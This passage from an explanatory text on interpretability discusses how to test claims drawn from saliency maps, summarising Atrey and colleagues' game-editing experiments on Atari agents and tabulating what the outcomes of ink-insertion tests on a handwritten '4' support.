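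Some networks' outputs hardly change when pixels are masked. Nishankar and colleagues found that this made one common faithfulness score indistinguishable from noise on modern vision transformers.

*MambaLIFT* (2026), which proposes an attribution method for a newer type of vision network, names one replacement in advance as its main test and then repeats the test with blurred patches. This makes it harder to pick whichever replacement favours the new method. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) also compares several replacements, but its method directly optimizes the insertion and deletion curves, so a good result on them is weaker evidence that its map explains the network.

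These disagreements are a bigger problem for ranking saliency methods than for testing a single reading. The prediction "adding ink here will lower the score for '4'" already specifies the replacement, so it doesn't matter that grey or blurred patches might give another result. A broader claim, such as "this region is important", should be tested with several replacements.

### Testing claims about game-playing agents

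Few researchers test their readings in this way. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) reviewed the use of saliency maps for agents, here neural networks that learn to play video games from the screen. Out of 90 papers, 11 used such maps to support claims about an agent's behaviour. These 11 papers made 46 claims, and only 3 of the claims had further experimental evidence. Some claims could not be tested, such as one that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

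Atrey and colleagues recommended stating which object the map marks, what the agent has supposedly learned about it, and what behaviour should result. They tested three such claims by changing the game itself. Editing pixels can produce a screen the game would never show, whereas moving an object in the game's code produces a properly drawn screen.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. The map strongly marked a tunnel through the wall, which seemed to support the popular claim that agents learn to aim at tunnels. The researchers tested this claim by moving the bricks sideways. If it were true, the marking should have followed the tunnel. The marking weakened when they moved the bricks left and strengthened when they moved them right, so it depended on the tunnel's location as well as its presence.

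In Amidar, a maze game, the map often marked the displayed score as strongly as the player's own figure. One explanation was that the agent used the score as a guide to its route. The researchers changed the display in four ways:

- resetting it to 0 every 5 to 20 steps
- replacing it with a random number every 5 to 20 steps
- holding it at one value for the whole game
- starting it at 3,000 and counting down

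All four changes affected how many points the agent earned, so the display influenced its play. But the map marked the display almost as strongly as before. The change in points correlated only weakly with the change in the map (0.041 to 0.274), and only one of the results was statistically significant. The map identified the display as relevant to the agent's play, but didn't show how much each change would harm it.

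The third claim was that the agent notices nearby enemies, because these seemed to stand out more in the map. Measuring the pattern over 1,000 frames was enough to cast doubt on this, since the correlation between distance and marking ranged from −0.298 to 0.119 across five enemies. When the researchers moved the enemies closer or further away, the correlation ranged from −0.063 to 0.039, which is practically zero.

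Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring possible explanations but can't establish them. That seems fair, although the experiments on tunnels and enemies mainly tested whether the map followed the object. An agent might still aim at a tunnel that appears only faintly on its map. The score experiment is more informative because it also measured how well the agent played. The study used three kinds of map other than Guided Backpropagation and LRP, but the same method would work for those two.

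### Interpreting the result

For the reading "the open top of this 4 supports '4' by staying blank", the possible results of adding ink are:

| Result | What it supports |
|---|---|
| "4" falls much more than with random patches, and "9" wins | The reading is right for this image, and the class depends on the gap staying free of this much ink |
| "4" falls much more than with random patches, but still wins | The gap supports "4", but filling it isn't enough to change the class |
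| "4" falls about as much with random patches | The network may be reacting to any added ink, so the test doesn't support the reading |
| "4" falls about as much with patches of near-zero relevance | The map doesn't separate important areas from unimportant ones here |
| "4" falls, and an unrelated class wins | The gap may matter, but the altered image may also look unfamiliar, so a more natural stroke is worth trying |
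| "4" hardly changes, and the pixels did change | The gap has little effect by itself, though it may matter together with other areas |
| "4" hardly changes, and neither did the pixels | The replacement was the same as the original, so the reading remains untested |
| "4" rises | The reading is wrong for this change |
| "4" falls with ink but not with grey or blurred patches | The gap must stay free of ink, but the broader claim that any change there matters is wrong |
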